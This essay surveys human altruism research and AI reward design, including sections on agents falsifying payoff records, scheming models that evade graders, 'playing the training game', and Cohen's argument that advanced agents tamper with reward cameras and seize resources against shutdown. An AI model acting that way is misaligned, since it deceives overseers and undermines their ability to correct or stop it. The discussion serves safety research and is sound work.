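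Rosa's visits may also be a habit, with no desire behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett (2015) that some helping is habitual. A habit repeats what earned rewards in the past, even when no reward is now on offer. Out of habit, Rosa would keep visiting after the coins stopped, just as she would if she cared about Ann. But she might also keep bringing a soup that Ann can no longer eat. Her visits show that she cares about Ann only if they outlast the reward and also change with what Ann needs.

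### Slote's argument from reinforcement

An old argument for egoism holds that because parents have to use rewards and punishments to teach children to care about others, people must care about others in order to get rewards and avoid punishments. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote gave this argument a scientific basis in the behaviourist psychology of the time. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, theories like B. F. Skinner's hold that people start with a few unlearned and basically selfish drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and that every other motive, including concern for others, develops from these through reinforcement.

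So far this is only a claim about origins, and Gay or Hartley could have agreed with much of it. To get to egoism, Slote also had to deny that acquired motives ever become *functionally autonomous*, or independent of the drives they grew from. His evidence was extinction, in which an acquired motive eventually dies away if we cut off every reward that ties it to the basic drives. Slote took this to show that the motive had been serving those drives all along.

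But the steamship also stops when its coal runs out. Suppose that every visit to Ann left Rosa miserable and that, after two years of this, she no longer cared to go. We would have learned that her concern needed something to sustain it. To show that she had been visiting for the sake of reward, we would want to know how she responds to her *beliefs* about reward. If she learns on Monday that her visits will never be rewarding again, and stays at home on Tuesday, then reward was probably what she was after. If she still goes on Tuesday, and her visits dwindle only over many bad afternoons, then experience is gradually changing what she wants, as it did when she was eight. (A habit would dwindle slowly as well, so this test can count against reward-seeking without establishing concern.)

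Extinction matters in practice, even if it doesn't support egoism. If Rosa learned to be kind through rewards, different rewards might teach her to stop, and Ann would take little comfort in knowing that Rosa had been sincere until then.

Later research has also weakened the premise about learning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that learning theorists now accept mechanisms well beyond conditioning, and that children as young as 14 months help people spontaneously, before they could plausibly have learned that helping benefits them. An egoist could answer that infants are born believing this, but would then have to give up the claim that they learned it from sanctions. Slote himself said only that there was "at least some reason to think" the theory might be true, and he seems to have rejected egoism later.

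In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo tried again with evidence from neuroscience, mostly from rats. She argued that the same brain centre drives motivation and produces pleasure, so what we ultimately want is an internal reward event. She admitted that this was highly speculative. Timothy Schroeder replied in 2004 that later work had undermined her argument. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues had manipulated rats' brains and found that an animal can be motivated to get something without enjoying it. If the brain's reward system can make an animal pursue what it doesn't enjoy, an action driven by that system need not aim at pleasure.

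### Batson's experiments

Daniel Batson's best-known experiment tests the idea that people help to end their own distress, which is very like Mandeville's idea about the baby and the fire.

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues report an experiment with 44 women students. Each watched what she thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. (Elaine was an actor on a recording.) After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

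The researchers varied two things. Some students could leave immediately if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. Each student also read a questionnaire showing Elaine's values and interests, which were either very similar to the student's own or very different. Earlier research suggested that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them. If concern for Elaine, rather than a wish for relief, motivated the high-empathy group, they should help even when they could leave immediately.

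| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Could leave at once | 18% helped | 91% helped |
| Had to keep watching | 64% helped | 82% helped |

Students who felt little for Elaine mostly left when they could, while those who felt more mostly took her place whether or not they could leave. Each group had only about eleven students, so the gap between 91 and 82 per cent is a single person. But other experiments in the series, with a different person in need and a different way of making escape easy, gave the same pattern. The exception was a study in which Batson's team told students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students with a good deal of empathy then left when they could. This fits a real but limited concern for Elaine.

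Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) later tested the egoists' objection that leaving the room might not end the distress. They varied how easily people expected to forget the sufferer, and empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget easily.

Another experiment came close to giving people Glaucon's ring. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) had students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend, and then invited them to spend time with her. In one condition, the notes and replies were in sealed envelopes, the questionnaires were anonymous, and Janet would never learn that the students had been asked. In the other, the experimenter read everything and Janet would know if the student refused. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more help than those told to stay objective, both in secret and in the open.

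The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a gap in this result. If students believed that God punishes people who ignore someone they feel for, they would have had a selfish reason to help Janet despite the secrecy of the sealed envelopes, and no experiment has systematically ruled this out. Nor has anyone ruled out that some helpers were following a norm. A student might befriend Janet because one ought to help lonely people, which would be neither selfish nor, strictly, concern for Janet.

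Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, proposed that when people feel close to someone, the boundary between self and other may blur, so that in helping her they are in a sense helping themselves. To measure this, they asked people to pick the pair of circles, from a set with increasing overlap, that best represented the relationship, and to say how readily they would use the word "we". They reported three studies in which this sense of oneness, and not empathy, led to helping. Batson's group found flaws in the methods, and when they ran two experiments without those flaws, the effect of empathy returned. Also, choosing overlapping circles doesn't mean believing that one *is* the other person, and only that belief would make the help self-interested.

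The basic link between empathy and helping looks solid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a preregistered online study of 680 people by William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) that clearly confirmed it. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the study also suggests that telling people to imagine someone's feelings may do little to raise their empathy, while telling them to stay objective lowers it. If so, the students who did most for Janet in the earlier studies may have done more only because the researchers hadn't lowered their ordinary sympathy.

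Batson claims only a tentative victory for altruism, and even that may be too much while explanations from religion and norms remain open. Still, he has made the simplest egoist explanations hard to believe. His experiments tested what people aim at when they help, and they provide little evidence about how people came to have that aim. Presumably nearly all the students he tested grew up with parents who praised kindness and scolded cruelty. If some of them did care about Elaine for her own sake, then an upbringing full of reward and punishment doesn't prevent unselfish concern. The experiments can't show whether reward and punishment helped to create that concern or only shaped something already there.

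### Human reward and reward in AI

In standard reinforcement learning, reward does two jobs. It teaches the agent, and it also defines what counts as success. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that in people these jobs belong to different things. He uses the example of a mouse that hears a sound, s, and then finds some cheese, s′, which gives it a reward r of 1. If V is the value that the mouse assigns to each situation, a standard learning rule adjusts it by the size of the surprise:

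$$\delta=[r+V(s')]-V(s),\qquad V_{\text{new}}(s)=V_{\text{old}}(s)+\delta$$

If the mouse expected nothing from either, δ is 1, and the sound now has a positive value. On the usual reading, V estimates future reward, so a mouse that follows V is in effect pursuing reward. De Font-Reaulx suggests instead that V estimates what he calls basic value, and that the reward signal is only evidence about it, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. An agent like this would have no reason to fake the signal, since doing so would only mislead it about what it was trying to achieve.

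This is De Font-Reaulx's proposal about how minds might work, and he has no experimental evidence for it. If it is right, a child could treat praise as a sign that helping is worthwhile without wanting the praise itself. But he notes that the learner may not arrive at the right values if the reward is systematically misleading, as sweetness can be about whether food is healthy.

One proposal for making AI safe is that it should learn what people value and promote it. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether such an AI should look to people's reward functions. He defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as having value for the purposes of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. Books, sports and particular friendships aren't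 included, because people have to learn to value them.

Butlin's test is whether a high-reward life would be good for the person living it. He finds some grounds for optimism. Such a life would include food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require real relationships, friends and family. It might also include knowledge and skill, since some researchers think people find progress in learning rewarding. But he also sees problems. If reward is a signal inside the brain, electrical stimulation could provide a high-reward life. The relation between reward and pleasure is uncertain. And people seem to learn values through several systems, which may not share one reward function.

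His list is also evidence against the idea that people care only about the rewards that taught them to care. Company may be innately rewarding to Rosa, but her friendship with Ann isn't on the list. An AI that promoted only her innate rewards might see nothing wrong in replacing Ann with an equally pleasant stranger, but to Rosa that would be a great loss.

Human and machine rewards also have different sources. Butlin cites the computer scientist Andrew Barto's observation that a standard reinforcement-learning agent receives reward as an input, while an animal has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. Rosa's parents could give her a coin or smile at her, but her own brain made the smile rewarding. She probably already enjoyed company when they began teaching her, and may have had some of the unlearned concern for others that toddlers show. An AI developer chooses the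 reward directly and can't assume any such concern, although a language model begins reinforcement learning with whatever it has learned from human writing.

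## What do agents learn when they are rewarded for helping others?

A developer who wants to train an AI for altruism must first decide what to reward. Other people's welfare is the natural choice, but training requires a numerical reward, and nobody can measure welfare directly. Researchers have used stand-ins, including another player's points, obedience to a moral rule, the range of choices someone has, and values inferred from people's behavior. A few have proposed rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent.

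### How an altruism weight can reward a lie

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

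Now suppose we train an agent on its own payoff plus λ times the other player's, the same formula that described Rosa's altruism. Its reward is:

| Agent's move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + λ |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns more when 3 + 3λ > 5, which means λ > 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating earns more when 5λ > 1 + λ, which means λ > 1/4. So once λ exceeds 2/3, cooperation is *dominant*, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. A developer who sets λ to 1 and sees the agent cooperate every time might think the problem is solved.

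The training process can use only the recorded payoffs. Suppose the agent has a third action that always gives it a payoff of 3 and leaves the other player with nothing, but records a payoff of 6 for the other player. This action earns a reward of 3 + 6λ, where λ is the altruism weight. Against a cooperator, it beats cooperating by 3λ, which is 3 when λ is 1 and 30 when λ is 10, so a larger altruism weight gives the agent a stronger incentive to falsify the record. Falsifying also beats defecting once λ exceeds 1/3, which is below the weight needed to make cooperation dominant. The developer could penalise falsifying, but a penalty of K that catches a fraction q of cases deters it only if qK exceeds 3λ, so doubling the altruism weight requires doubling either the penalty or the detection rate.

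If we recalculate using the other player's true payoff, falsifying the record earns 3 and cooperating earns 3 + 3λ. Cooperation is better by 3λ, so a larger λ gives the agent a stronger reason to leave the record alone. That is reassuring, but a large λ is dangerous if it multiplies the recorded payoff instead.

The calculation tells us what the reward favours, but an agent that never tries the third action may simply learn to cooperate.

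### Rewarding points and rules

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model on rewards of this kind. They used a small version of Google's Gemma 2, with about two billion parameters, and had it play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Their payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which lowers the λ needed for dominance to 1/3. They compared four rewards:

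| Reward | What the model earns in each round |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own points |
| Deontological | −3 if it defects against an opponent who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Its own points plus the opponent's, so λ = 1 |
| Game + deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for the same offence |

The prompt labelled the two moves "action1" and "action2" and did not mention cooperation. It included a table of payoffs, a report of the previous round and the question of which move would achieve the highest possible score. Any output other than these two moves earned −6. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

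After 1,000 episodes of training, the model rewarded for its own points had learned to defect, and the utilitarian model had learned to cooperate. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. It also learned to cooperate more generally, though its reward did not favour cooperating with a defector. The model with the combined reward also almost never defected against a cooperator, but otherwise cooperated about half the time.

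The researchers also rewarded models for their own points for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. These models partly unlearned their selfish strategy. They cooperated less than models given a full course of moral training, but in later tests they played much like models that had received only moral training.

To see what the models had learned, Tennant and colleagues tested them on four new games, with new names for the moves and an opponent who played at random. The deontological models still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian models almost always cooperated, even in a game where each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and nothing otherwise. Against a random opponent, defecting in that game gives each player 2 points on average, and cooperating gives each of them half a point. Cooperating is worse for both players, so no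 altruism weight of zero or more can explain it. The utilitarian models had apparently learned to cooperate because training had always rewarded cooperating. They were not maximising the joint score or following the prompt's request for points.

The models may not even have learned to cooperate. When the researchers restored the original action names but swapped their meanings, the morally trained models appeared worse and the model trained on its own points appeared very moral. That model had learned to choose "action2", which used to mean defecting and now meant cooperating. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table also made it look cooperative. When the researchers replaced the table with a choice between cleaning with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean alone, all the models chose more nearly at random, though they still leaned the way they had been trained.

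The training gave these models habits rather than altruism or reward-seeking. The habits carried over to similar games but depended partly on the names and order of the moves. A much larger model could follow the payoffs better, which would help it serve the other player and also notice a third action like the one above.

### Rewarding an increase in another's choices

Points in a game are easy to record, but people's goals are often vague or contradictory. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, asked whether an agent could help someone without knowing what that person wants. Whatever your goal is, you will usually do better if you can get to more places and do more things. They therefore rewarded a helper for increasing the choices open to another agent, the "leader":

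$$\pi_A^*=\arg\max_{\pi_A}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_A^{t}\,C_L(s_t)$$

Here π_A is the helper's policy, C_L(s_t) is the leader's choice in situation s_t, and γ_A sets how much the helper's future rewards count.

They measured choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* counts the situations the leader could reach within n steps. *Entropic choice* also accounts for how likely each situation is, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next move. It is 2 bits if the leader is equally likely to go any of four ways, and 0 if the leader is certain to go one way.

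The simplest tests took place on a small grid. In one, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper stood on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In a more complex game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper earned nothing for apples, but it learned to help the leader about as well as an agent that shared the leader's reward.

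In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for a leader's immediate choice learned to protect it from pursuers, and did so better than helpers given the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the leader's reward mostly changed only when a pursuer caught it, while its immediate choice gave the helpers something to learn from at every step. In the apple and tag games, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, so the helpers didn't have to work it out themselves.

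A test without movement gave a similar result. A helper shared out three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the kinds. When the helper shared them out at random, about 34 per cent of the consumers' attempts to consume a resource failed. When it was rewarded for how much choice the consumers had, the failure rate was about 8 per cent, the same as for a helper trained on what the consumers wanted.

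The helper could also do harm. In another grid, the leader's apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the leader could reach it without help. If the helper looked only one step ahead when measuring how much choice the leader had, but gave a lot of weight to future rewards, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. A dead end has few places to go, so blocking the entrance kept the leader's measured choice higher. When the helper measured choice over a longer horizon, it stayed out of the way.

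Franzmeyer and colleagues treat this as a matter of choosing the right settings, but the measure itself also has a problem. Someone who knows where she is going has almost no immediate choice by this measure, because her next step is predictable, so a helper might increase her choice by making her hesitate. People also sometimes want fewer options, like the smoker who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes. More choice is useful for most goals an agent could have, but not necessarily for the goal of the person being helped.

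### Learning how much people give

A developer could try to copy an altruism weight from people instead of choosing one. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a cooking game in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player cooked onion soup in one half of a kitchen. The chef in the other half had to walk further for onions, and the player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between them, but this left less time for the player's own soups. The players didn't know that the other chef was a computer program.

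In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each group that would produce similar behaviour. If having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's.

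Oliveira and colleagues tested whether these values would carry over by giving them to agents in a new problem. At each step, an agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent, while both had expenses to meet. The values applied to *having* money, so a donation mattered most when the other agent had none. An agent that gave away its last unit would lose the reward of 1 for having money and receive a penalty of 1 for being broke. With either group's values, the agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The agent with the Latino group's values gave more often.

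The agent seems to have applied generosity learned in a kitchen to money, with the researchers linking the two for it by telling it that "other agent has onion" was a case of "other agent has the resource". They did not check whether the two groups of people would differ in the same way when giving away money. The difference between the groups may not be cultural, since 78 per cent of the White players were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino players, and the researchers say that gender may also have affected sharing.

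The inferred weights may also reflect a liking for passing onions, the problem Villin and Dimitrakakis addressed by varying an agent's companions. Sharing also wasn't a fixed trait in this game, since players whose partner helped them in the second round shared more in the third, while those whose partner didn't help shared about as much as before.

An agent trained this way will be about as altruistic as the people it learned from, as far as the developer's list of features can describe them. Oliveira and colleagues point out that it could also pick up those people's prejudices.

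### Kindness based on the agent's own predictions

All these rewards depend on points, positions or possessions. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) argues that a language model trained on human approval may learn only to appear kind. If its developers also gave it an internal drive, such as a drive to increase its own influence, it might seem selfless while seeking power. He therefore proposes an internal drive for kindness, defined as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward.

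A model can't observe a person's reward, so Hewson has it use its own. The model writes a reply to someone, then writes the message it predicts the person will send next. It swaps the name labels so that the person's message appears to be its own, calculates the reward it would have received for writing that message, and trains on that reward. The procedure assumes that people want what the model is rewarded for and would respond as the model would.

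Suppose a woman whose mother has just died asks for help with the funeral arrangements. A good reply might lead her to write "thanks, can't talk now", which would score badly as a message from an AI assistant. Under this measure, a reply would count as kinder if it prompted her to send a long, cheerful and informative message. Hewson accepts that the assumption behind this measure will be "far from the truth". He also notes that the model might agree to treat a third person unkindly, because only the person in the conversation counts.

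The design could also produce a version of the false record. The same network writes the reply and predicts how the person will respond, so training could raise the score by making the predictions more optimistic without improving the replies. A second paper by Hewson, *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024), describes a design that would reduce this risk. One part of the network chooses what to do and learns from reward. Another predicts what others will do and learns only from its prediction errors, so reward doesn't directly favour optimistic predictions, though the two parts share some weights. The paper also extends kindness to everyone the model knows about, now and in the future. Hewson has not tested either proposal, and he leaves open how the model would learn what other people find rewarding, which kindness most depends on.

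He also mentions a proposal by Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) that bases altruism on *self-other overlap*, which roughly means representing others the way one represents oneself. This is close to the sense of oneness that Cialdini's group thought might explain human helping. But an AI can't look after someone just by treating her as another copy of itself, because she gets tired and hungry and it doesn't.

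### Rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning systems might inform the design of safe AI, calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviourist. Tennant and colleagues call their moral rewards "intrinsic", but those rewards are also behaviourist because they depend only on the moves and the points.

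Byrnes thinks behaviourist rewards will eventually produce agents that scheme, meaning they act docile while watching for chances to misbehave. Suppose an agent tells 100 lies in training and the grader catches 80. The agent loses reward for those 80 and keeps it for the other 20. The developer meant to penalise lying but has penalised getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn the difference. He thinks the argument will also apply to language models if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning and much less on what they learned from human writing.

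He sees hope because people also learn from reward, yet many of them are not like this. In his account, the brain has some innate drives that respond to what a person is thinking. One, which he calls *sympathy reward*, makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that she is suffering, even if she is far away. Another, *approval reward*, makes it pleasant when people we admire think well of us.

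He uses the example of a spider to explain why it matters that a thought can trigger the reward. Suppose evolution had given us a reward function that responds only to the sight of a big spider. If you saw one and closed your eyes, the bad feeling would stop, and you would gradually learn not to worry about spiders you can't see. If the reward function also responds to the belief that a spider is nearby, closing your eyes won't help, and you will go on avoiding spiders. In the same way, a person with sympathy reward can't fully escape a friend's suffering by leaving the room.

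An agent with a working sympathy reward would know that the other player had received nothing even if the record had been altered, so the lie would bring it no satisfaction. The advantage of 3λ would become a disadvantage. But the agent could still gain by not finding out how the other player had fared, much as people avoid news that would upset them. It could then assume the best.

Approval reward might help in a different way. Byrnes thinks people constantly imagine how they look to others, and that this gives them a little of the pleasure of real approval, which we call pride. Pride is often about what we are doing now rather than what we will get later. People sometimes stand by a principle even though they expect everyone around them to scorn them for it. He wants an AI to have some desires like this alongside its goals for the future. For example, an AI that only wants people to end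 up in control could satisfy that desire by taking over now and handing back power later, but this wouldn't satisfy an AI that wants people to *remain* in control.

Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build such an AI. Developers write reward functions in code, but an AI forms its own concepts as it learns, and nobody labels them. To reward sympathy, the code would have to pick out whichever pattern in the network stands for a person's distress. The strength of each drive would also matter, since he thinks people with almost any innate drive at an extreme tend to suffer for it. Developers would probably need trial and error to find the right settings, and an AI could do well in their tests but still feel compassion for other AIs and none for people. Automating the search wouldn't help if every reward function it could choose from were bad.

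A good reward function would not guarantee a good motive either. An agent plans using what it has learned to value, which can differ from what would earn reward. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be intensely rewarding. Some people who are already addicted take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function to match their values. Similarly, even if a developer managed to give an AI a sympathy reward, the AI might come to value something else and want to switch the sympathy off.

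## Does reinforcement learning favour agents that pursue the reward itself?

An agent's values can differ from its reward function, as when an addict takes medication to block the effects of his drug. Several researchers doubt that the values of very capable AI agents could stay different from their reward functions. They argue that a system that earns reward better than any person could is almost certainly trying to earn it. Critics reply that reward changes a system without giving it a goal, so the claim that the system ends up wanting reward needs a separate argument.

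### A perfect score seen through a camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that reinforcement learning favours agents that pursue the reward itself in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a developer with a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

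The number on the box has so far matched the number the camera records, so two theories of reward fit the agent's experience equally well. On the *distal* theory, reward equals the number the box displays, and on the *proximal* theory, it equals the number the camera records. An agent that acts on the distal theory will try to improve the world, while one that acts on the proximal theory will try to get a 1 in front of the camera.

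Cohen went through the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. It has six assumptions:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay a small price for information that is useful later.
3. It does not start out thinking the distal theory vastly more likely than the proximal one.
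4. Testing the two theories is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game it can win.

To defend assumption 1, Cohen describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to guess what earns points and check its guesses. He thinks many valuable jobs are similar, because the worker has to find out along the way what counts as success. In a forum comment, he makes the same point without mentioning desire, saying that an agent would fail at certain tasks if it couldn't test rival theories of which events lead to reinforcement.

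Cohen has designed an agent that violates Assumption 2, but he had to do so deliberately, and he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

Assumption 3 fails for a chess program. The theory that winning earns reward is simple, whereas the proximal theory would have to include the planet Earth, a computer, and people who could interfere with it. A rational chess program wouldn't use a move to test the proximal theory. But if an agent has to understand computers and cameras for its work anyway, the proximal theory adds little complexity to what it already believes.

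If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs an experiment. For example, it might place a sheet of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal theory, and from then on the agent aims at the number the camera reads.

The developer could try to prevent this by staging the experiment herself and pressing a button to signal that the reading doesn't count. Cohen points out that the agent can still suppose that reward is whatever the camera sees *unless someone presses the button*. Enough such experiments might make the proximal theory so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to study whether that could work.

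The last two assumptions make the experiment dangerous. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. If more energy would raise its chance of perfect reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, its goal gives it no reason to forgo the improvement, even though people need some of that energy to grow food. Overwriting the memory cell that stores the reward wouldn't be enough by itself, because people would notice and switch the agent off.

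A pure reward maximiser would still gain by cutting its chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, though the difference looks trivial to us, because no amount of reward is enough to satisfy its aim. A weaker agent with the same aim would behave well. Cohen says that if it couldn't take over, anything that looked bad would get it shut down, so tampering would be a poor way to earn long-term reward. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore little evidence about what a stronger version would do.

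The argument also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would waste much of that time on an experiment, and would be very unlikely to take over the world in the time left. Cohen thinks short horizons are a promising safeguard, with two complications. First, an agent that cares about the next hour might find a way to break the clock, so the developer has to consider how long that would take. Second, a short horizon in the training rule doesn't guarantee one in the agent. *Scheming AIs* cites work from 2020 in which a "myopic" learning method led very simple agents to optimise across episodes.

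### Graders who make mistakes

Unlike Cohen's box, real graders make mistakes. In a 2022 report, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that these mistakes favour a model that exploits them. Suppose people rate a model's work on a wide range of tasks. An honest, helpful model will usually score well, but its raters will overlook some faults, enjoy some flattery and mark down some unwelcome truths. In those cases, a model that works out what the raters will reward, and supplies it, scores higher than an honest one. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". The charity's ten bad ratings in a thousand were mistakes of this sort, but here they occur across every kind of work the model does.

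Correcting the errors one by one may not help much. Once the charity corrects its ratings of restaurant plans, a model that only learned to praise those plans loses its advantage, but a model that plays the training game detects the new standard and searches for the next error.

To do this, a model needs what *Scheming AIs* calls *situational awareness*. It must understand that it is in training, what the training will reward, and roughly how the world works. Carlsmith expects this by default in advanced AIs that do real tasks on the live internet, because the understanding is useful and the information is available. In *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads* (Cold Takes), which accompanies her report, Cotra wrote that the models of the time lacked the awareness and creativity to play the training game, so few experiments on them could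 change her mind. Researchers now run such experiments on models that reason about their graders.

Cotra's argument also covers a model that pursues high ratings only as a means to something else. Carlsmith describes one such model, which expects high ratings to bring more power to itself or to other AIs.

Bengio and colleagues use the analogy of a grizzly bear to reach much the same conclusion as Cohen about any agent that aims at reward and becomes able to control it. The dispute is over whether training produces such an agent.

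### Reward as a force that changes the network

Alex Turner thinks reinforcement learning will not usually produce a reward optimiser. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines this as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward.

His argument is about *policy-gradient* methods, the family that includes the usual procedures for training language models. In the simplest case, with one action per episode, they change the network's weights θ in the direction

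$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

The gradient of log π points towards weights that make the chosen action more probable. The reward only multiplies this step, so a larger reward produces a larger adjustment. Nothing in the formula gives the network the reward as a goal.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts litter in a bin. While it works, the robot's network is presumably processing litter and bins, so the button strengthens dispositions to notice litter, pick it up and carry it to a bin. Later the robot becomes clever enough to realise that it could change its own network by pressing the button. Turner doubts it would, because training has never strengthened thoughts about the button, and pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again. A robot that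 cares about tidiness would have a reason not to press it, since a desire to press the button would distract it from picking up litter.

Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. He withdrew this in November 2022, saying it is not always true of policy-gradient methods, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction leaves less reason to be confident in any account of which thoughts training strengthens, including his account of the litter example. But it gives no reason to return to the idea that the network must come to want reward.

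Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't have to mean selecting for agents that want reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their aim. He also points out that if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Nobody expects a robot that does all its work in a blue room to come to value blue walls. Turner thinks the claim that an agent will come to value reward needs a special argument, just as the same claim about blue walls would.

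Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that they typically assume the agent keeps trying every action. An agent that met these conditions would eventually travel to the other side of the world for cocaine if the cocaine were rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore like that, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. An agent that has never pressed the reward button gets no reinforcement for pressing it, however much reward pressing it would have brought.

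He sets several limits on all this:

- The essay covers *model-free* policy-gradient training, in which the agent learns directly how to act without using a learned model of the world to plan. He thinks the main lessons carry over to planning agents, but that the set-up will strongly affect which values they develop.
- A broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, while each task-specific habit gets reinforcement only from its own task.
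- He had not analysed what happens when the network starts out as a trained language model.
- Some other algorithm might produce reward optimisers reliably.

The middle two limits describe how companies train language models today. Turner also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires about reward. He admits that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

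### The assumption that divides them

Turner's essay doesn't go through Cohen's six assumptions, but we can infer that he rejects part of assumption 1. He can accept that an advanced agent will know where its reward comes from, since the litter robot understands the button. But he denies that the source of reward is also the source of *what the agent is trying to maximise*. If he is right, the agent has little reason to hold up the sheet of paper.

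Cohen would instead say that the robot is so convinced of the distal theory that it never considers the alternative, which violates assumption 3. In Hear This Idea, he says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" are two descriptions of one agent. He prefers the first because it shows that the developer is relying on an enormous bias towards one of two theories that the robot can't tell apart from its experience. The robot needs that bias to be safe, and someone should be able to say where it comes from.

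He also replies without using the word "reward". Any agent that must learn on the job what to aim for has to treat some observation as evidence about its aim. In a new video game this might be the score, and for an assistant it might be hearing a user say "perfect, that's great". That observation arrives through something physical that the agent can interfere with, such as a microphone. So even an assistant that has never thought about its training could end up pursuing the sound of praise.

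This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent is safe as long as it has no concept of reward. But treating praise as evidence differs from treating it as the goal. A nurse can use her patients' faces to judge whether the painkillers are working without wanting to threaten them into smiling. On de Font-Reaulx's account of reward, an agent like her would treat the sheet of paper as a corrupted reading and attend to the box instead. Cohen could fairly answer that this is another case where assumption 3 fails, and that a developer can't count on that failure without knowing how to bring it about.

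Cohen says that evolution is slow and can test a disposition only in real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted us to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate the equivalent of sperm banks and adjust the policy in advance. He concludes that better algorithms will be much quicker to discard policies that earn less than the maximum reward. If he is right, Turner's comparison with evolution gets weaker as training improves, though it still shows that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it.

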